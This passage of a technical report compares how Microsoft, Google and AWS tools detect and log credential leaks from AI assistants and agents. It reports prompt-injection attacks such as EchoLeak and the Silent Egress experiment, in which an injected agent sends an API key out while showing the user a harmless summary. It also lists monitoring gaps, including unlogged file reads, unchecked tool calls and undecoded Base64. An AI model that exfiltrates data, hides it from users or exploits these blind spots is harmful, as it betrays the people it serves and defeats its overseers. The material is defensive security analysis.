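The arrangement ended five months later, on 1 July 2026. Since then, companies have needed a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, to get threat protection for Foundry agents. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* that this increases costs for customers who already had the features. Microsoft says that the original Defender plan still covers models in Foundry, such as those from Azure OpenAI. A company with both a Foundry agent and a chatbot that calls such a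 model directly may therefore need two products to monitor them.

Microsoft says the new version of Defender can inspect user prompts, tool calls and tool responses for agents in Agent 365, and block risky actions before they happen. It lists credential exposure and data exfiltration among the threats covered. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* also describes monitoring for leaked credentials in agents built with Foundry and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's simpler tool for making agents. Tool calls often include a destination, such as a web address or an email recipient, so inspecting them could give investigators a much better idea of where data went. Microsoft's overview still labels the agent protection as a preview, and the features available depend on how the agent was built.

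Blocking also takes some setup. rodtrent explains that the default rule only records suspicious activity, while custom rules can stop it. Companies that had already configured Agent 365 to block such actions had to recreate their rules, because the old ones stopped blocking on 1 July. Any company that missed the notice may believe its old rules still work.

Investigators also have limited time to use the evidence. Microsoft keeps the inputs, outputs and user identifiers from agent sessions for up to 30 days, but keeps data shared with Defender XDR for up to 180 days. If a team learns in the sixth week that somebody is using a stolen key, it may still find the alert but not the record of the agent's session.

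## Blocking rules and access records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The billing chatbot reads company data through an account its developer set up, and Defender can't identify the person asking a question unless the developer adds that information. Employees sign in to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and Microsoft runs each prompt with the permissions of the person who wrote it. Copilot can search that person's email, files, chats and meetings, but not a colleague's private mailbox.

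Microsoft therefore always knows which employee made a request. The risk is that most employees can open far more documents than they have ever read. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that, without blocking rules, Copilot processes every document its user can access. An intruder who takes over one account with a Copilot licence can then have Copilot search all of those documents. EchoLeak showed that an attacker may not need to take over an account.

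Companies can use data loss prevention (DLP) rules in Microsoft Purview to keep some data away from Copilot, even when the employee is allowed to open that data. The rules cover Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. By November 2026 they also covered Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026). Rule changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

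### Blocking prompts that contain sensitive data

A company can block Copilot prompts that contain certain sensitive information types. Purview scans each submitted prompt before Copilot searches company data or the web. If Purview finds a match, Copilot doesn't answer and shows the employee a message that the company has blocked this kind of information.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) describes a test of a DLP rule using a prompt that asked Copilot which employee a Social Security number belonged to. Copilot could normally try to answer from files, emails and Teams conversations, but it declined when the rule was on.

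Companies can choose from more than 300 built-in types or define their own. Microsoft suggests adding the code name of a confidential merger, so that Copilot refuses any question that mentions it. The rule does not accept types made by document fingerprinting, which recognises a form, such as a tax form, from samples.

The rule checks only what the employee types. The prompt "What is the password for the billing database?" contains no password, so Copilot can look for the answer and display it. The rule helps keep employees from pasting keys into conversations, but it does little to stop someone from using Copilot to obtain one.

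Microsoft's default policy for prompts may protect a company less than the company thinks. The policy starts in simulation mode, so it records matches and raises alerts but blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting. It looks for about 90 types of data, nearly all of them national identity, tax, health and bank account numbers. Only two are credentials, both for Microsoft's Azure cloud, so an employee could paste in a GitHub token or an ordinary password without triggering the policy. It also looks for IP addresses, so if a company enforced it unchanged, Copilot might refuse to help an engineer with a server because the question included the server's address.

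When a prompt triggers a rule, administrators can see an alert in Purview and Defender with the policy name, the type of sensitive data and the context of the attempt. Microsoft has announced that prompt blocking is generally available, although its documentation still listed it as a preview in June 2026.

### Keeping sensitive prompts out of web searches

Copilot sometimes searches the web to improve an answer, which can send part of the employee's question to a service outside the company's Microsoft 365 data. A company can prevent this without blocking the whole prompt. If the typed text contains one of the chosen types, Copilot skips the web search and answers from internal data, provided the employee's licence includes access to it.

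This restriction is much milder, because an employee who asks about a customer's account number still gets an answer from the company's own records. The rule also covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot. It has no effect until an administrator creates a policy, according to Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026). Microsoft (2026) marked the feature as launched on 12 June.

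Hoitingh notes that an administrator has to choose between blocking prompts and blocking web searches. A company that wants both can use separate rules, such as one that refuses prompts containing passwords and another that only keeps account numbers out of web searches.

Here too, Purview checks the text the employee typed. Microsoft's description does not cover sensitive data that Copilot finds in a document and then includes in its own search.

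### Excluding files and emails by label

A *sensitivity label* is a tag such as "Confidential" or "Internal" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. A company can set a rule that stops Copilot from using anything with a particular label. Purview checks the label of each item Copilot would draw on, and Copilot answers without the contents of the excluded items. Microsoft introduced this rule in November 2024, and it is generally available.

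The employee sees a message that company policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. Since autumn 2026, a company can link that message to its own explanation (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). But the excluded file can still appear among the answer's citations, and a name such as "Redundancies, Leeds office" can itself reveal sensitive information.

Before this rule existed, labels could already stop Copilot from using the contents of a protected file, but Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) points out that Copilot could still find the file by searching its metadata, such as its title. The new rule has not entirely solved that problem, since Microsoft says that excluded files may still appear as citations.

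According to Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, the rule also does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. The only files it covers are those in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announces an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere. In those three programs, Purview checks the label when the file opens, so a label that someone adds while working on a file does not affect Copilot until the file is reopened.

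A bigger weakness is that a label records how somebody classified a document, which may not reflect what it contains. The person who wrote the instructions for the billing export probably labelled them "Internal", if they chose a label at all, even though the fourth paragraph contains a database password.

### Outside email, attachments and unlabelled files

Microsoft is adding rules for some of these gaps. One, in preview since June 2026, makes Copilot ignore email from outside the company. Purview compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains, without reading the message. The rule would have kept the EchoLeak email away from the model without recognising it as an attack. But Copilot would be much less useful to a salesperson whose inbox is mostly customers' messages. The rule is off by default, and Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and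 Copilot Chat* puts general availability in early 2027.

Employees can also attach files to a prompt, but Purview does not scan them. Hoitingh (2026) confirms in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* that this was still true on 1 December for both uploaded and linked files. If Copilot refuses a prompt, the employee can therefore upload the same text in a document.

Microsoft has announced scanning of attachments and linked files, and a rule that would block files containing sensitive data even if they have no label. The rule would protect the password in the export instructions if the detector recognised it. Hoitingh expects most of the features announced at Ignite, Microsoft's November conference, to enter preview in January 2027. For Cowork, Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January as the estimate for both preview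 and general release, and says the rule will apply to files and emails that Purview has already classified.

| Rule | What Purview checks | When | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sensitive prompts | Typed text | Before Copilot processes the prompt | No answer | Generally available |
| Block web searches | Typed text | Before a web search | An answer from internal data only | Generally available |
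| Exclude labelled items | The label on a file or email | When Copilot would use the item, or when an Office file opens | An answer without the item's contents | Generally available |
| Exclude outside email | The sender's domain | When Copilot would use the email | An answer without the email | Preview |
| Exclude unlabelled sensitive files | Sensitive data in the file | When Copilot retrieves the file | An answer without the file's contents | Announced |

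None of these rules checks Copilot's finished answer for credentials. If a password gets into an answer, the security team has to use the records to work out what happened.

### What an audit record contains

Microsoft writes an audit record each time somebody uses Copilot, as long as the company has auditing on. The record identifies the user, the time and the program in which the conversation took place, such as Word or Teams. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* confirms that it also covers the Microsoft 365 files that Copilot accessed and any sensitivity labels on them. Microsoft's list of audit properties describes the individual fields:

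| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| AccessedResources | The name, type, address and ID of each file, email or other item |
| SensitivityLabelId | The ID of the item's label |
| Action and Status | What Copilot did with the item, such as reading it, and whether it succeeded |
| PolicyDetails | The policy that blocked or restricted access to the item, if there was one |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in the item |
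| JailbreakDetected | Whether Microsoft detected a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt |
| AISystemPlugin | The extensions Copilot used, including "BingWebSearch" if it searched the web |

XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The XPIA flag is attached to a particular item, so an investigator can see which email or document contained the suspicious text and remove it. The jailbreak flag is attached to the user's message. A record with only the XPIA flag therefore suggests that the employee was a victim. A record with neither flag does not rule out an attack, since Copilot's prompt injection classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

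### From a record to a leaked password

Suppose the billing database's log shows that somebody used the export job's password from an unfamiliar address. The security team wants to know whether the password came from Copilot. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. They search the audit log for Copilot interactions in the days before the login. One record shows that an employee in marketing used Copilot on Tuesday afternoon, and that Copilot successfully read a file called "Billing export instructions.docx". Neither injection flag is set.
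2. They look up the label ID, which is a long code, and find that it stands for "Internal". The record says nothing about credentials.
3. They follow the file's address and look up which sensitive information types Purview has found in it, or run a detector on the file themselves. The result is "General Password".
4. They check the version of the file that existed on Tuesday, because somebody may have added or removed the password since.
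5. They retrieve the conversation itself to see whether Copilot's answer contained the password.

The third step is necessary because the record has a field for labels but none for sensitive information types. Microsoft's training material says the record's fields can help confirm whether sensitive information was involved, but they do this well for a file labelled "Highly Confidential" and badly for this one.

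The last step needs another source because the audit log contains only metadata, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. The text of prompts and answers has to come from Purview eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence in legal and compliance cases. Microsoft's guide to its investigation tools confusingly lists "prompt content" as logged metadata, but the documented fields for messages contain an ID, the jailbreak flag and a marker that separates prompts from answers, with no text.

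Without the conversation, the investigator knows only that Copilot read the file, not whether it used the file in its answer. Copilot may read several files and use one sentence from one of them. The record also doesn't show whether the marketing employee ignored the password, copied it into an email or never noticed it. If Copilot searched the web, the record shows that it used Bing but has no field for the search terms. The investigator can therefore use the record to answer the questions about the store and the user quite well, but needs other sources to answer the rest of the five questions about a leak.

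In March 2026 Microsoft announced a tool to find passwords and other credentials before anybody asked Copilot about them. The Data Security Posture Agent in Purview was to use a language model to search chosen locations for private keys, API tokens and Microsoft account credentials. It would give each finding a category, a risk score and a confidence score, and put it on a task board for the team. The preview was due to reach customers by early April. On 5 October Microsoft cancelled the general release without giving a reason, saying only in *Credential scanning in Data Security Posture Agent* (2026) that it had decided "not to move forward with this change at this time".

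### File accesses missing from the log

Copilot may have read a file even if the audit log has no record of it. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted files that Copilot had summarised. Korman, who had been testing a product that relied on the log, also found that a user could cause the omission deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files without leaving the usual record.

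Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it fully by 17 August. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says that in between, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", issued no CVE number and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. To explain the missing number, Microsoft first said that it issues CVE numbers when customers have to take action, and later said that the flaw was not rated "critical". Only the later explanation fits its handling of EchoLeak, which received a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install.

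Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, according to Pistachio. The gap could therefore affect records over a long period, and it could also occur by accident. A company such as a hospital that must prove who read certain files can't rely on its Copilot records from before 18 August 2025 to show that nobody read them.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* independently tested the fix by having Copilot summarise a document. In that single test, the record listed the files that Copilot had consulted. This does not fill the gaps in older records, but Microsoft also keeps records of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes for compliance purposes, and those may still contain a summary of a file that the audit log left out.

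### Unlogged changes to Copilot Studio agents

In late August 2025, the monitoring company Datadog found that Microsoft's audit log omitted some administrator changes to Copilot Studio agents, although Microsoft's documentation said the log recorded changes to the agents' settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change left no record: changing how users log in to an agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it.

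These settings control who can use the agent and whether that use is recorded. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and turned off its detailed conversation log. Copilot's ordinary audit records would not have covered these conversations, because they require a signed-in user. The company could then have lost data with no record of the settings change or the conversations.

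Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change now appeared. In November, however, changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix. In January, one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and Datadog published its findings eight days later with the disagreement unresolved.

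Datadog sells software that analyses these logs, but its account is fairly credible because it gave Microsoft its test data and acknowledged the original fix. A company that depends on these agents would do well to check the agents' current login and logging settings directly and periodically, rather than wait for a change to appear in the audit log.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

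In January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where companies had rules to exclude them. Customers first reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. According to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, Microsoft said in the advisory that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in those two folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

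TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft deployed a fix and continued to monitor the problem. In a statement to WFMD, Microsoft said that the users had written the emails themselves and denied that the fault had given anyone extra access.

That makes the fault less serious than some headlines suggested, because an employee who asks for a summary of their own sent email learns nothing new. But companies also exclude confidential email to keep it out of the context window, where an instruction hidden in another message could make Copilot send it elsewhere. During those weeks, the rule did not provide that protection for two folders that hold much of what an employee has written. Companies can find out what Copilot read in that period by searching their audit records for the confidential label's ID, if Microsoft recorded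 those accesses correctly.

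## What Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services report

A company that builds its billing chatbot on Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS) can buy a filter that checks prompts and responses for sensitive data. Google sells Model Armor, and Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails. Microsoft Defender alerts the security team after the model has written a credential, whereas these filters return their results to the application during the conversation, so the application can withhold a password before anyone reads it. The company's logging choices largely determine what the security team learns afterwards.

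### How Model Armor checks a conversation

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the application submits the user's prompt to Model Armor, which returns a verdict. If the prompt passes, the application sends it to the model, then submits the model's response for a second check before showing it to the user. The model can run on another company's cloud.

Model Armor checks prompts and responses against a *template*, which is a saved set of filters with a threshold for each filter that needs one. Google recommends separate templates for prompts and responses, because injections are more likely in prompts, while leaked data and malicious links are more likely in responses. Administrators can also set minimum requirements for every template in a project.

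The filter for sensitive data has a basic and an advanced mode. Basic mode covers six categories:

- credit card numbers
- US Social Security numbers
- financial account numbers
- US individual taxpayer identification numbers
- Google Cloud credentials
- Google Cloud API keys

Basic mode has no category for a database password, a GitHub token or an Amazon key in the billing chatbot's reply. Google describes the basic list as limited and mainly meant for the US, and recommends advanced mode.

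Advanced mode uses templates from Sensitive Data Protection, Google's general detector. An inspection template lists the infoTypes to find, including any custom types defined by the company. A de-identification template specifies how to replace what the detector finds. Model Armor only reports matches if it has just an inspection template, but it also returns a redacted copy of the text if it has both. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, custom types have also been able to match a document's metadata label since April 2026, so a company can filter a file by its assigned classification as well as its contents.

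The company also chooses what happens after a match. In *inspect only* mode, Model Armor logs the match and lets the text through. Google suggests starting in this mode to find out how many harmless messages the filter would stop. In *inspect and block* mode, Model Armor logs the match and returns a verdict to block the text. The software that called Model Armor has to do the blocking, so the user still gets the password if the developer's code doesn't act on the verdict.

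### What a Model Armor finding contains

Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot to remember their taxpayer number. The finding has three parts:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| infoType | US_INDIVIDUAL_TAXPAYER_IDENTIFICATION_NUMBER | The kind of data |
| likelihood | LIKELY | The second highest of Google's five levels |
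| location | 26 to 37 | The position of the number in the text |

The finding includes the taxpayer number's type and its position in the prompt, but not the number itself. An investigator needs the original prompt to recover it.

In another example, advanced mode redacts the IP address in a prompt about whether anything malicious is running on 1.1.1.1. Model Armor returns the question with "[IP_ADDRESS]" in place of the address, along with the infoType and the number of bytes it changed. The application can safely store this version, but a model can't answer the question from it. Redaction works better for data that the model doesn't need, such as a key in a failing command.

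Each filter also reports whether it ran, and developers need to check this. If a text is too long for the sensitive data filter, the result is "SKIP_DETECTION". An application that looks only for "MATCH_FOUND" would treat the unchecked text as clean.

### Google's logs and the missing user

Google Cloud's *Configure logging* compares two kinds of log for Model Armor. Cloud Audit Logs record who called the service, when, and with what status, but not the conversation text. Platform logs, which the customer has to turn on, record the full text of every prompt and response with the filter results, even when no filter found a match. Anyone with permission to view private logs can read them.

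Google does not recommend platform logs for production or sensitive data unless the company sends them to a store with strict access controls. But Google also says inspect-only mode gives no useful information without Cloud Logging. A company that follows the advice to start with inspect-only mode could therefore copy the credentials it is trying to protect into a log that many people can read. An application that calls Model Armor directly can avoid this by saving only the findings it gets back.

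Finding the user takes more work because, when the billing chatbot calls Model Armor, the audit log records the chatbot's service account, which is the same for every employee. The developer can attach an ID to each request and record which employee each ID belongs to, much as Microsoft's customers have to add user details for Defender. If nobody did this before the leak, the investigator has to match the records by time and content.

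Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, records the user, but in a different log from the finding. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* explains how to connect them:

1. Take the session token from the correlation ID in the Model Armor entry.
2. Convert it to the same notation as the tokens in the Gemini Enterprise log.
3. Find the Gemini Enterprise entry with the matching token.
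4. Read the user's identity from that entry.

Google supplies a script for this. It is wise to test it before an incident, because the Model Armor entry alone can show that a Social Security number appeared in a conversation without identifying whose conversation it was.

Findings are easier to trace when they involve an agent's tool calls. If the agent reaches its tools through Google's Agent Gateway and the company has turned on tracing, the Model Armor entry includes an ID that links it to the rest of the agent's activity, so an investigator can see which call triggered the finding. Google released this integration in preview in April 2026, after previewing one for its own MCP servers in December 2025. The logs for those servers can include complete tool calls and responses, which may show where data went.

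### What Model Armor does not examine

Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without the rest of the conversation. Like Amazon's filter, it may therefore miss a password sent as the chatbot's entire reply, even though the employee's question shows what it is.

Google also tells developers to submit only the user's latest message to Model Armor as the prompt, without the earlier conversation or the system prompt. An application that follows this advice does not include retrieved wiki pages in that check. If a retrieved page contains a password and the developer does not check documents separately, the model can receive the password, and Model Armor cannot detect it until it checks the response.

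Model Armor also doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL-encoded text before checking it, so it can miss leaked secrets even when there is no attacker. Kubernetes configuration files normally store secrets in Base64, which anyone can decode. An employee who pastes such a file into a chat exposes its passwords, but Model Armor checks only their encoded form. The same limitation would apply to the Back-Reveal model, which encoded personal data before sending it out.

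Model Armor has stricter limits for images than for text. It can check one JPEG, PNG or BMP image of up to 4 MB per request, and only in Google's US and EU multi-regions. It can check the text of a Word file or PDF but not the pictures inside, so it would miss a password in a screenshot pasted into a Word document.

When a response is streamed, the user sees it while the model is still writing it. Model Armor can collect the pieces and check them together, or check each one as it arrives. Checking each piece as it arrives is faster, but it can separate a password from the words that identify it. Google released both options as a preview in May 2026.

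### Types and actions in Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models. A *guardrail* is a saved set of filters, and the application specifies which guardrail to use in each request to the model. Bedrock then checks the prompt before sending it to the model and the response before returning it to the application.

The sensitive information filter has 31 built-in types, mostly for personal and financial data, but also for passwords, PINs, AWS access key IDs and AWS secret keys. The password type gives Guardrails an advantage over Model Armor's basic mode in the billing example, at least if the response also contains some explanation. AWS offers no built-in type for other companies' API keys, so customers have to write a regular expression to catch a GitHub token or an OpenAI key.

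These custom patterns can be up to 500 characters long, but they don't support lookaround, which checks the text beside a match without including that text in the match. To mask a 40-character string only when it follows the word "token", a company would have to include the word in the pattern, so the filter would mask the word too.

For each type, the company chooses one of three actions:

| Action | What the user gets | Where the detection appears |
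|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed message in place of the whole response | The trace |
| Mask | The response with a label such as {PASSWORD} in place of the value | The trace |
| Detect only | The original response | The trace |

The *trace* is a detailed report that Bedrock can return to the application with the response. A company can set different actions for prompts and responses. For example, it could mask a password that an employee pastes into a prompt, so that the model can still help with the rest of the command, but block any response that contains a password.

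### What a Bedrock result contains

In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a model's response contains an invented customer's name and email address, and the guardrail masks both. The user reads "My name is {NAME} and my email is {EMAIL}." The trace contains an entry for each value:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| type | NAME | EMAIL |
| match | Alice Henderson | alice.henderson@example.com |
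| action | ANONYMIZED | ANONYMIZED |

The match field contains the original value. If the response had contained the billing password, the type would have been PASSWORD and the match would have been the password itself. AWS returns the original value so that the application can use it in its own logic.

Defender's redaction makes it hard for an investigator to tell which password was detected. Here the trace shows the matched text, so a company with forty database passwords can compare it with its own records and replace the right one. But anyone who can read the trace can also read the password.

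Turning the trace off hides some of what the guardrail did. Bedrock gives the same general status, "guardrail_intervened", whether it blocked a response or masked part of it. According to AWS, an application can tell that masking occurred only from the trace. In detect-only mode, Bedrock also reports findings only in the trace. AWS therefore advises developers to treat the trace as sensitive data and keep it out of ordinary response logs.

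When a response streams to the user, Bedrock can either check each piece before releasing it or release the text while the check runs in the background. With the second setting, a user may read a password before the guardrail finds it. SearchLeak exploited similar timing in Copilot.

### Tool calls in Bedrock

When an application attaches a guardrail to a model request, the guardrail does not examine the descriptions of the available tools, the arguments the model writes for a tool call, or the results the application returns to the model. This applies to all of the guardrail's filters, including the one for prompt attacks.

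The guardrail can miss data that the billing agent leaks through a tool call. Suppose the agent queries the billing system, and the result contains a customer's account number. The agent then copies the number into a ticket that an outside contractor can read, and tells the employee that it has opened a ticket. The guardrail examines the employee's question and the final message, which are both harmless, but it doesn't examine either tool call.

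Developers can create another gap by accident. Bedrock lets them mark which parts of a request the guardrail should check, for example to avoid paying to recheck the whole conversation at every turn. Once they mark one part, the guardrail generally skips the rest, although AWS says filters for particular words are an exception. The guardrail checks the system prompt only if the developer marks that too. A developer who marks only the employee's latest question could therefore leave retrieved documents unchecked.

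AWS offers several ways to check tool calls. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes code for agents built with Strands, an AWS toolkit. The code checks the user's message before the model runs, the arguments before a tool runs, and the tool's result before the agent uses it. If the account number appears in the arguments for the new ticket, the code can cancel the call.

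The sample code needs some work before a company relies on it, because it checks an argument only if its value is plain text. Many tools accept lists or nested structures, such as a list of email recipients or a record with several fields, and the sample would pass these through without examining them.

In June 2026 AWS announced InvokeGuardrailChecks, a more flexible interface for such checks, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Developers can submit text to it at any point, including before and after a tool call. It only detects problems, so the developer's code must decide whether to block, mask or continue. Its findings also differ from those in the trace. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a finding for an email address contains the type, a confidence score of 0.8 and the address's position, but not the address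 itself. Developers can set their own threshold for the score, which the ordinary filter does not allow.

One call returns at most 1,000 sensitive items and sets a "truncated" flag if there are more. Code that masks a long customer export needs to check this flag, or it could mask the first 1,000 items and release the rest unmasked.

Both methods depend on the developer adding a check to every relevant step. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), AWS announced a way to enforce checks outside the agent's code. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway passes requests between agents and their tools. Guardrails at the gateway can examine a tool's inputs and outputs, whatever the agent's code does. At launch, this worked in five AWS regions.

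A gateway is the better choice for shared company tools because it still checks calls from an agent whose developer forgot to add a check. But it can examine only the calls that pass through it. The Antigravity attack read Amazon keys by running a command on the developer's own computer, and that command would not have passed through a gateway for remote tools.

### How monitoring makes another copy

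Monitoring can add to the propagation that Kenney and colleagues describe. Suppose the billing password is on a wiki page, and the guardrail masks it in the chatbot's response. The employee never sees the password, but AWS's tools may still have made three copies:

1. The application put the wiki page in its request to the model. If the company logs model requests, the log's input field contains the original request, including the password.
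2. The match field in the trace contains the password.
3. Another field in the trace contains the model's response from before the masking.

If the application saves the trace in its debugging log, it creates another copy of the password, so a successful block can leave the password in more places than before.

AWS recommends protecting the request log with a separate masking feature in CloudWatch, its logging service. This works only if CloudWatch detects the password, and it may not, because the detectors use different types and rules. Google's platform logs can also expose passwords, because they contain complete prompts and responses.

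Companies still have reasons to keep some of this text, because without it an investigator may be unable to tell which key leaked or whether the detector made a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to send the type, position and request ID to the security team's ordinary tools, and briefly keep the original text in a store that few people can open. The team should also search that store when looking for copies of a leaked secret.

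### Who read a stored secret

The filters examine conversations, so they do not show where a password came from. Storage scans and cloud audit logs can help with that.

Google's Sensitive Data Protection can scan stored datasets as well as chat messages. If the billing team scans its documents before connecting them to the chatbot, the scan may find the password in the export instructions, and the team can remove it. After a leak, a scan can help find the original and other copies of the leaked data. Google Cloud recommends that companies scan the data they use to train AI models or to answer questions with them.

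A scan does not show who has read the data. For Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, the Data Access audit logs record when an account reads or writes data, but the company has to turn them on. Logs of configuration changes are always on, so a company that never turned on the Data Access logs could find out who changed a model's settings but not who read its data.

Companies can keep passwords and keys in AWS Secrets Manager, and their applications fetch them from there when needed. AWS records every request to Secrets Manager in CloudTrail, its audit log. An investigator can search by the secret's name to see requests for it from the past 90 days, or for longer if the company has set up a permanent record. The console shows only one AWS region's events at a time, so the investigator has to search in the right one.

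Each CloudTrail entry identifies the account or role that made the request. If the billing password leaked on Tuesday and an unfamiliar role fetched it on Monday night, the investigator has a good lead that a chat filter could not have provided. detection.fyi's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* describes a rule that searches CloudTrail for one identity fetching many different secrets in quick succession, which is highly unusual and may mean that someone is harvesting them. Each entry includes the secret's ID, so the team knows which secrets to replace.

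These CloudTrail records have two important gaps. First, the chatbot normally fetches the password under its own role, so the records show the same identity for every employee. To find the conversation behind a request, an investigator has to match the request's time with the chatbot's logs. Second, CloudTrail records the retrieval of a password only when the request goes to Secrets Manager. If someone has copied the password into a wiki page, the chatbot can read it there without creating an entry.

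### Microsoft, Google and Amazon compared

Microsoft is the most useful for finding the source of a leak, because a Defender alert can identify the data store behind a response. Amazon is the most useful for identifying the leaked value, but it creates another copy of that value. Google's findings are safer to share, though an investigator learns less from them unless the company has kept the original text.

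All three providers report little about where the data went. A filter can show that a response contained a password, but not whether the recipient forwarded it. The table covers applications that companies build themselves, and its Microsoft entries describe Defender for Cloud.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | The kind of credential | The infoType and its likelihood | The PII entity type |
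| Particular item | A redacted value | Its position in the text, or no position if the text is redacted | The original value |
| Store | The data store behind the response, when the alert includes it | Not in the finding, but a storage scan can locate copies | Not in the result, but CloudTrail shows requests to Secrets Manager |
| User and application | User, IP address and application name, if the developer supplies them | The calling account, with the user in another log or in the developer's records | Not in the result, so the application has to record them |
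| Destination | The user who made the request | The tool call, if it passed through a monitored route | Not in the result, but the tool's logs may show it |
| Tool calls | An alert for unusual tool use, and inspection of calls and results through Agent 365 | Calls through Agent Gateway or to Google's MCP servers | Not covered by a guardrail on the model request, but separate checks or the AgentCore gateway can cover them |
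| Detected value | Redacted in the alert, though Purview may store the full text | Absent from the finding, but present in platform logs if the company turns them on | Present in the trace and possibly in request logs, but absent from InvokeGuardrailChecks findings |

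## How much the detectors miss

The cloud tools can report a leak only if a detector recognises it. Detectors sometimes miss leaks, and they can raise so many false alerts that nobody investigates the real ones. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often each happens, but there is much less evidence about the cloud tools.

### Thefts that leave the reply clean

Checking a chatbot's reply doesn't catch a secret that leaves by another route. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how many thefts a company could miss this way. They built an agent around Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context window, which also contained invented sensitive data such as an API key. The page contained instructions to send that data to a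 server the researchers controlled.

The researchers put the instructions in one of four parts of the page. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the data in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent sent at least one request to the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88% (89% in the paper's abstract). It sent none in another 120 runs with harmless pages.

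In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless-looking summary. Lan and colleagues conclude that checks on the reply would have missed these attacks. They did not test this, but the conclusion is reasonable because a filter can't find a key in a reply that doesn't contain one. An Amazon guardrail attached only to the model request would also miss such attacks, since it does not examine the arguments of tool calls.

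The 88% includes any request that reached the server, even one without the key. When the instructions asked for a single request, the agent sent one in 99% of runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 97%. When the instructions asked it to divide the data, the agent sent something in 77% of runs, but the first request contained sensitive data in only 26%. Lan and colleagues take this drop as evidence that divided data is harder to detect. But even a fragment of the key would have counted as sensitive data, so the drop may also show that the small model struggled with longer instructions.

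The conditions favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt contained little except the format for tool calls, and nothing cleaned up the page's text before the model read it. They tested only one small model, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. However, developers also train models to resist such attacks, and this experiment can't show which effect is larger. The 88% rate applies to one poorly protected agent and can't be used to estimate the rate for commercial products.

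### Defences in the prompt and on the network

Lan and colleagues then added defences to the simplest version of the attack and ran each one 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and tags together | 57% | 57% |
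| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on requests | 23% | 0% |
| Randomness filter on requests | 0% | 0% |

The defences in the prompt were only instructions to ignore the attacker, and the model often didn't follow them. The list of allowed domains worked regardless of what the model did. The agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt.

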